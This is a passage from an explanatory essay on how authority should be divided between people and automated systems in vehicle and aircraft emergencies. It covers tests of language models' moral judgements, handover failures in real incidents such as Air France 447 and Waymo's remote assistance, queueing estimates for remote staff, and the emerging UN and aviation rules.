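Larger models came closer to the human averages. The distance was roughly proportional to S^(−0.10), where S is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Ten times as many parameters therefore reduced the distance by about 21%, and halving it would take about 1,000 times as many. Models that reasoned at length before answering also came closer, but the benefit was greatest for small models and, in Takemoto's fitted equation, disappears at around 550 billion parameters.

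The distance measures agreement with people, not moral quality. A model that ignored age completely, as German law demands of cars, but matched people on everything else would be 0.49 away from the human averages, which is the size of the human age effect. A model could therefore reduce its distance by discriminating more by age. For comparison, one of Takemoto's fitted equations puts a typical model with a trillion parameters about 0.71 away.

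### Sensitivity to wording and language

A model's answers can also depend on details that have nothing to do with the people in the road. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated part of Takemoto's first study and found a flaw in how he generated the dilemmas. When the groups differed in size, the first option spared the larger group about 75% of the time. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to favour saving more lives, with an effect of about 0.50, even though it ignored the group sizes.

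They balanced the options, then put each dilemma to four open models in 16 formats, changing only details such as labels, order and punctuation. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of the dilemmas. The smaller Llama 3 8B did so for 1.3%. The larger model was most consistent when the choice was between humans and pets or between more and fewer lives.

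This flaw may also affect Takemoto's newer results, since he used the same method to create the dilemmas. Oh and Demberg found that some of the larger models favoured one label less strongly. Part of the improvement with size could therefore come from this weaker bias, with no change in the models' moral judgement.

The models in the 16-format test date from 2023 and 2024, so their results are poor evidence about today's best systems. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. All five answered that it is permissible to pull a lever that diverts a trolley from five workers to one. This case, like a famous accident, is so well known that it is a poor test of a model's judgement.

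*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) shows how to check for this problem. One version of the prompt names the trolley problem, while another describes the scene without naming it, in case the name triggers a standard answer. Other versions reverse the order of "yes" and "no" or avoid the first-person wording "Should I", in case it makes the model refuse to answer.

Even models that give stable answers may not reflect the range of human opinion. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' answers to real-life moral problems with people's. The models' answers matched people's when most people agreed, but when people were divided, the models' answers missed much of the disagreement and drew on a narrower set of values. This is a serious weakness for dilemma cases, where people are often divided.

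The language of the question may matter too. Takemoto cites two studies from 2024 that tested models on such dilemmas in several languages, and he considers cross-cultural checks essential. Awad and his colleagues, who studied people, still found the three groups of countries when they included only visitors who had relied on the pictures. If a model's answers changed with the language, a crash's outcome could depend on whether engineers had written the car's instructions in Spanish or Japanese.

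*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) adapted the survey about sacrificing passengers and asked language models to answer as if they were in the car. A model has no life to protect, so its answer cannot reveal the self-interest that made people reluctant to buy the car they approved of.

### Moral performance and moral competence

The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that many people prefer language models' moral advice to that of the New York Times's ethics column. He warned, though, that a model "can perform well but not understand".

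*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in Nature in 2026, proposes better tests. May wrote it with Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and other researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The paper distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The difference matters in an emergency because a model that reaches good answers for the wrong reasons may fail as soon as the situation changes.

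Competence is hard to test partly because a model may repeat text about a dilemma from its training data without working through the dilemma. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, and they recommend new questions whose answers cannot have been in the training data. Testers should also ask each question in several formats, since models have sometimes given opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question.

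Another obstacle is that moral decisions depend on many considerations at once. The researchers suggest changing one detail at a time, including some that should make no difference. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week shouldn't matter.

A test for emergencies could work the same way. A model might have to choose between landing a damaged aircraft in a field and on an empty road. Adding a school bus to the road should count heavily against landing there, but changing the airline's name should have no effect. Handling hundreds of unfamiliar cases like this well would be much stronger evidence of competence than matching the Moral Machine's averages.

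It is difficult to decide which details are relevant. Many visitors to the Moral Machine treated age as relevant, but German law forbids cars to take it into account. Because moral views differ between cultures, Haas and her colleagues propose, among other measures, tests designed for particular cultures. These tests help with differences between countries but don't address disagreement within a country.

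Other researchers have tried different standards. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) score how well a model identifies and weighs the relevant features of a case, using ethicists' answers as a baseline. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes testing whether a model's judgements fit together before deciding which values it should have. This avoids choosing a human standard, but a consistent model can still be wrong, as a car would be if it always protected its passengers, however many pedestrians it killed.

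These newer tests are a response to a common weakness in the field. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical abilities of language models and argue that tests of these abilities rely too heavily on whether a model's verdicts match people's. Low scores can also mislead. RIET Lab, a research group, tested whether twelve leading models could apply a moral principle to a case. Follow-up experiments suggested that much of the models' poor performance came from the required answer format and the task's framing.

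May doesn't think any current system is morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter standard that also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Current models don't meet that standard, and better answers alone would not be enough to meet it.

### From answers to actions

Virtual reality tests are slightly closer to real behaviour than surveys are, although nobody in them is in danger. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), people drove a simulated car through dilemmas, including some that involved sacrificing themselves. They generally spared the greater number, as the surveys would suggest.

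The tests of language models are even less like a real emergency. A written dilemma states exactly who is in the road and what will happen to them, while a car has to work this out from its sensors. Speed is also a problem. Takemoto gave his reasoning models only half as many dilemmas because they took longer to answer. A language-model copilot might have time to reason during a three-minute glide, but a car may have less than half a second.

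Surveys can help lawmakers predict which rules the public will resent, and tests can help engineers reject a language model whose answers change when someone relabels the options. Both are much weaker evidence of what a driver or a computer would do in a real crash, because the survey respondents were not in danger and the language models were not controlling a vehicle.

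## What a shared emergency role would require

Computers respond faster than people, and in emergencies that designers planned for they usually control a vehicle more precisely. People have sometimes noticed and used facts that no designer planned for. A shared role would have to use both abilities without depending on sudden handovers, which failed in Tempe and on Air France 447.

### Dividing authority by the time available

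One proposal is to divide authority by the time left before the last action that can still prevent serious harm.

| Time left | Who decides | If no person responds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 2 seconds | The machine acts | The machine acts anyway | Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to resume control |
| Tens of seconds | The machine proposes; a person accepts, changes or refuses | The machine carries out a safe default | US Airways 1549 had about 28 seconds in which to turn back |
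| Minutes or more | A person leads, with machine support | The machine keeps the vehicle safe and alerts someone else | The Qantas crew used their time to find out what still worked |

Some companies already work roughly this way. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, it braked and stopped by itself. A remote agent then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. BSI (2023), the British standards body, similarly defines remote assistance to exclude driving, responding to system failures and any immediate safety-critical intervention.

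The case in the middle row is the hardest to design for, because the machine needs a default action that is safe to carry out without permission. A car can usually stop, and Garmin's Autoland has a reasonable equivalent for aircraft, which can't stop in the air. The Air Current reports that the system first holds the wings level and maintains speed, or climbs if there is high ground nearby, while it works out where to land.

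That default suits an aircraft with working engines. On US Airways 1549, flying straight ahead while waiting for an answer would have lost the chance to turn back. A better default might have been to begin a turn towards the airport while the crew decided. The right default depends on the type of failure, and designers have to choose it in advance, so the foresight argument still applies.

One objection is that emergencies change speed. The Air France crew had a manageable problem for most of a minute before the aircraft stalled. The machine would have to keep recalculating the time left, and its estimate could be wrong. Each shift of authority would also require a handover. Designers could reduce the number of handovers by making it harder for the machine to give control back than to take it. For instance, a car might take over with two seconds left but return control only when the driver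 has at least ten seconds and has confirmed they are ready. The drawback is that a driver who is right may have to wait to regain control.

Another objection is that people may approve whatever the machine proposes. In a 1998 simulator experiment by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots received an automatic message that falsely reported an engine fire while the engine's other instruments looked normal. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down.

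A human check is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose that 5% of a machine's proposals are wrong, that pilots reject 2% of the good ones, and that both errors do equal harm. If the pilots catch 60% of the wrong proposals, the combined error rate is 3.9%, lower than the machine's 5%. If they catch only 30%, the combined rate rises to 5.4%, worse than the machine alone. The pilots have to catch more than 38% of the wrong proposals to reduce the error rate.

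Airlines could measure how often pilots catch a computer's wrong proposals by including some in simulator sessions. They could also give pilots alternatives to compare, as the computer copilot built by Bhattacharyya and colleagues does by listing other landing sites on request. When there are minutes to spare, the crew could name their own choice before seeing the computer's. With only twenty seconds, neither step is practical, so a safety calculation should not count the pilot's approval as an independent check.

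### Who may override whom

Airbus's hard limits can stop a startled pilot from stalling the aircraft, while Boeing's soft limits let a pilot exceed them when that is the only way to escape danger. Engineers could combine the two approaches by making the software's authority depend on the quality of its evidence. The software could override the pilot only if independent sensors agreed, harm was imminent, and the intervention ended automatically once the danger had passed.

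Auto GCAS, the fighter system that pulls the aircraft up just before it would hit the ground, comes close to this standard, though pilots can override it. The original MCAS on the 737 MAX did not, because it relied on one sensor and could push the nose down repeatedly. Airbus's software followed the principle on Air France 447 by turning off its stall protection when the airspeed readings disagreed. The crew then had less protection just as they became confused, so software that withdraws should at least make clear which measurements and controls still work.

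People need limits too, especially on when they can tell a machine to proceed after it has stopped as a precaution. On 12 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the software sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past. There was no crash, and five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

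All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned had said that their software would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, points out that this case casts doubt on that assurance. Under a safer rule, an instruction to stay put would take effect at once, but permission to proceed would need a second agent's agreement if the car's sensors still showed signs of a hazard. This would take more staff time and could lengthen the queue of waiting cars in an event like the San Francisco blackout.

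A pilot who has collapsed cannot keep final authority, so the aircraft has to detect the collapse. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *D-8 Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, describe several proposals for this, including body sensors, cameras, software that checks for expected control inputs, and a version of the railways' dead man's switch, which a pilot would have to press from time to time. They judge the sensors and cameras not yet good enough, and note that European privacy law restricts the use of the personal data these would collect.

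False alarms are a serious problem because pilots rarely collapse. At 0.45 collapses per million flight hours, a detector that gave one false alarm every 10,000 hours would produce about 220 false alarms for each real one. Healthy pilots would therefore need an easy way to cancel the takeover. A pilot who intended to crash could also cancel it, and would pass any test of whether they were awake.

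Requiring a second person, on board or on the ground, to approve any descent towards high ground could make it harder, though not impossible, for a malicious pilot to crash an airliner. The Germanwings descent lasted ten minutes, which would have been long enough to seek approval. The aircraft would have to follow the pilot's command if the radio link failed, because otherwise a crew with a real emergency and a broken radio might be unable to descend. A malicious pilot might therefore try to disable the link, and a criminal on the ground might try to misuse it.

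### Showing what the machine assumes

Three crews in the A350 study left reverse thrust out of their landing calculation, perhaps by mistake. If the display had shown "assumes no reverse thrust" next to the distance, they could have checked the assumption at a glance.

A machine should show the assumptions that would change its advice if they were false. For US Airways 1549, a planner might have displayed a route to LaGuardia with the words "assumes no engine power" and the number of seconds left to turn. Listing every assumption would be useless in an emergency, because the crew would have to search for the one that mattered.

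Before a flight, pilots also need to know how the system works and how safe it is. The manual supplement for the King Air's Autoland described only in general terms how the system works, and The Air Current could not establish whether many operators had developed formal training for it. A healthy crew deciding whether to leave Autoland on would also want to know how far its undisclosed safety standard falls short of the airliner target of no more than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours.

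### Noticing that a routine no longer fits

The Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a woman because it carried out a pull-over routine that suited most collisions. To prevent such errors, engineers could specify the conditions that must hold before each routine starts and the results it should produce. A pull-over after a collision would require the software to have located everyone near the car. If the software had lost track of a pedestrian, the car would stay where it was. If the car started to move and met more resistance than expected, it would stop.

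Aircraft software could make similar comparisons. The Qantas crew tested how their damaged A380 responded after each configuration change. A computer could make a small control input, compare the aircraft's response with its model's prediction, and warn the crew if the two differed.

The checks would sometimes stop a routine that was working well, and a stationary car can be in danger too. When its checks fail, the machine should generally take the action that is easiest to undo. A parked car can move later, for example, but an injury can't be undone. It is harder to build such checks into software trained on examples, because the software may report high confidence about a scene unlike any in its training.

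When software detects a problem and requests help, the answer must also be correct and arrive in time. Waymo's software requested help when it was uncertain in Austin and during the blackout, but the answer in Austin was wrong, and many answers during the blackout came too late.

### Keeping people practised and involved

Anyone expected to lead the response to an emergency lasting several minutes has to stay capable of doing so. Given the simulator studies' findings on surprise and fading skills, training should include unannounced failures and sessions in which crews navigate and diagnose faults without automated help.

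Airlines teach communication, workload management and decision-making under the name crew resource management. A lone pilot arguably needs this training more than a pair does, because nobody else is there to notice if the pilot misjudges the workload. Yet according to Rutten and colleagues, EASA proposed in 2014 that initial training in these skills for complex aircraft should last at least 8 hours for single-pilot operations, compared with 24 for crews. A lone pilot has less teamwork to learn, which explains part of the difference.

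Drivers get far less training than pilots, and many misunderstand what their cars can do. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, warns that people mistake hands-free systems for self-driving ones. Some then trust the system too much and pay less attention, while others distrust it and switch it off.

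Machines might adjust their help to the person's state. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combined physiological and behavioural data to estimate an operator's mental workload, so that a machine could offer more help when the workload rose. This could relieve an overloaded pilot, but the pilot learns less about the situation when the machine takes over tasks. Such a system should probably take over simple tasks, such as radio frequency changes, before diagnosis.

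Another way to keep people involved is shared control, in which the driver and the computer both act on the steering wheel. The driver feels the computer's corrections as a gentle force and can push against them. In a 2012 simulator study of 42 drivers, Mark Mulder, David Abbink and Erwin Boer found that shared control reduced the largest deviations in bends by about a tenth compared with driving alone, and required less steering effort. Full automation reduced them by about a third, but left the driver with nothing to do except watch.

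In a 2015 experiment, Sebastiaan Petermeijer and colleagues had 32 people drive a simulator with several types of steering guidance, then switched the guidance off without warning near the end of each drive. Continuous guidance kept the car closest to the centre of the lane, but drivers steered worse for a short time after losing it. Guidance that acted only when the car strayed more than half a metre also prevented large errors, and losing it did not make drivers steer worse.

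These results support shared control for steering, but they come from lane-keeping in a simulator. A sudden swerve is harder to share. If the computer steers left around a pedestrian while the driver steers right, the two forces may cancel and the car may go straight on, so in the last second or two one of them has to override the other.

### How many remote helpers a fleet needs

Remote staff could supply human judgement to cars that have no driver, if enough of them are free. If a company has 1,000 cars and each needs 30 seconds of help once an hour, that adds up to 30,000 seconds of work per hour. One person can do 3,600 seconds of work in an hour, so about eight people are busy on average. If each car needs help every five minutes, 100 people are busy on average.

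Eight agents would not be enough for the first fleet, because requests would occupy 8.3 agents on average and the queue would keep growing. Requests also arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random and their length varies as standard queueing formulas assume, nine agents would leave about three-quarters of the cars waiting, with an average delay over all requests of 34 seconds. With twelve agents, fewer than one car in five would wait, and the average delay would fall to about 1.4 seconds. The busier fleet would need roughly 112 agents to do as well. That is proportionally less spare capacity, because random peaks partly cancel out in a large group.

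Even this calculation fails in a citywide crisis, because the requests are not independent. If all 1,000 cars sent requests at once, twelve agents could answer 24 a minute, and the last car would wait about 42 minutes. The San Francisco blackout produced such a surge. SFCTA reports that city officials criticised Waymo's response times to emergency services and city staff, which in one case reached almost an hour. A company can prepare for surges by keeping reserve staff or by letting the cars proceed without an answer. Letting them proceed is much cheaper, but it is safe only if the software can handle the situation without help.

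Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars. If every request took 30 seconds and all the cars were driving, those agents could handle at most one request per car every 21 minutes. If requests took two minutes, the limit would be one every 86 minutes. Waymo has not disclosed how often its cars make requests. At the city hearing in March 2026, it declined to state its ratio of remote staff to cars, although it had published the worldwide figures two weeks earlier.

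Waymo disclosed that half of its remote assistance staff work overseas, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. According to the Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only the company's US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped car. Senator Markey asks in his report whether the agent in the Austin case lacked an American licence or saw outdated pictures. Neither seems likely, since the agent worked in Michigan and the bus was standing still.

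### Delay and lost connections

Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. With a delay of 250 milliseconds in each direction, a car at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres between sending a picture and receiving a reply, and much farther once the agent's time to look and decide is included. The half-second delay hardly matters when a stopped car needs advice about a blocked road.

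Remote driving is more sensitive to delay. The Markey report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make it dangerous, and May Mobility, one of the seven companies, reported a worst-case delay of 500 milliseconds. According to the report, nobody has established how much delay is safe for remote assistance, and no federal standard exists.

If the connection fails, many of the cars pull over or stop until it returns. That is sensible for one car on a quiet street, but if a mobile network fails across a city, a whole fleet may stop at once. In February 2021, human-factors experts from the International Ergonomics Association warned United Nations negotiators not to assume that remote handling is a workable backup for a car in trouble, according to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

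California adopted stricter rules in April 2026, some of which take effect in stages. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also close an area electronically, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. In two minutes, twelve agents who spent 30 seconds on each car could direct 48 cars. A company with more cars in the area would need software that sends the instruction to all of them, and cars that can find their own way out.

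### Meaningful human control and misplaced blame

A person can be part of the process without being in control of it. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

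The school bus incident in Austin shows why the tracking condition is useful. A person's answer sent the car forward, but the car's behaviour did not respond to the reason for the law, which is to protect children crossing the road. An automatic brake that reliably stops for children would track that reason better, even though nobody approves each stop. Meaningful human control is therefore compatible with letting the machine act alone in the last two seconds.

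Tracing requires more than a name on a form. The King Air pilots had legal authority over their aircraft, but the manual supplement did not mention that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and try again. If a vehicle had blocked the runway and the pilots had waited for the system to climb away, whoever left that fact out would surely have been partly responsible. A critic could reply that hundreds of engineers work on a modern system and none of them understands all of it. Companies could partly meet this objection by appointing someone to approve the whole design, with enough time to review it and the authority to reject it.

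The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for a failure over which they had little control. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. She used Three Mile Island and Air France 447 as examples.

According to The Air Current, the King Air pilots "almost certainly would have been faulted" if Autoland had crashed the plane, whether or not they had the information to supervise it. The Tempe crash is a mixed case because the operator's inattention and the software's late warning both contributed. Operators should answer for a decision only if they had the time, information and means to make a different one.

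Dividing authority by time would make this test easier to apply. The maker should answer for the result when the machine acts alone, and a person should answer for a choice made with several minutes and good information. When the person has only tens of seconds, much of the responsibility should stay with the people who designed the machine's proposal and its default. California has moved partly in this direction by letting police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. France separates the role of the operator who carries out remote interventions from that of the supervisor responsible for checking that staff follow the procedures, according to its transport directorate, DGITM (2024).

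### The United Nations rules for automated cars

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, approved the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. They are not yet in force as a binding regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to take effect in about a month, but under the official United Nations notice (2026), countries have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. It therefore cannot take effect before about 30 January 2027.

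The rules require an automated car to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", a phrase from the January draft described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is a better standard than the average driver, but it doesn't specify how quickly such a driver reacts or how much they would slow down outside a school.

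In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers should explain how they apply the standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), they could use a reference driver model or judge the car's behaviour more directly, and account for national differences. This flexibility is useful because careful driving differs between countries. But a company could pick the approach that suits its product, so regulators would need to see its assumptions and test alternatives.

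The regulation relies less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on a safety management system, in-service monitoring and a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). This is reasonable because no list of tests could cover every emergency, but it makes the result depend on how thorough the auditors are.

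Two gaps in reporting matter for emergencies. SAE, the engineering body behind the six levels, pointed out in April that a company need not report a car that reaches its minimal risk condition in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). A car that stopped on a railway crossing might count as a success. The reporting items also appear to include cases when a car needed remote help, a figure the American companies refused to disclose. But negotiators agreed to give no guidance on that item, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so companies may count such cases differently.

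The rules for remote staff are also unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* describes a submission containing a count of 19 references to remote functions in the regulation, which defines only remote termination. The submission proposes that negotiators define monitoring, assistance and intervention in the next version. Until they do, two companies could give the same job different names and training.

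### Rules for aircraft

Aviation regulators already let equipment take the place of a second pilot in some small aircraft. The HondaJet may fly with one pilot only if its autopilot is working and the pilot has the normal and emergency checklists. European operating rules would have to change before large airliners could fly this way. Rutten and colleagues explain that the manufacturer would also have to show that one pilot could manage every task in all phases of flight, including command decisions. Regulators are stricter about airliners partly because a crash can kill ten or a hundred times as many people.

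The existing rules for emergency systems leave room for the pilot's judgement. The King Air's manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, although the FAA says that a partially incapacitated pilot may also use it. When the pilots left Autoland on, their employer defended the decision by citing the captain's authority to depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires. That authority is valuable in situations that rule-makers did not foresee, but it also makes the captain answerable for using equipment in a way that its makers never tested.

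EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning sorts systems into three levels. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person as part of a team, and Level 3 covers advanced automation. The paper gives detailed guidance only for the first two. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on turning this work into formal requirements. In its 2024 roadmap on AI safety, the FAA likewise favours gradual introduction, and distinguishes software that finishes learning before it enters service from software that continues to learn. The FAA also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with people.

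Under this approach, learned software will probably first be used in the cockpit to advise pilots in emergencies that last for minutes. Conventional software, whose behaviour engineers can verify more completely, would still act alone in the last few seconds.
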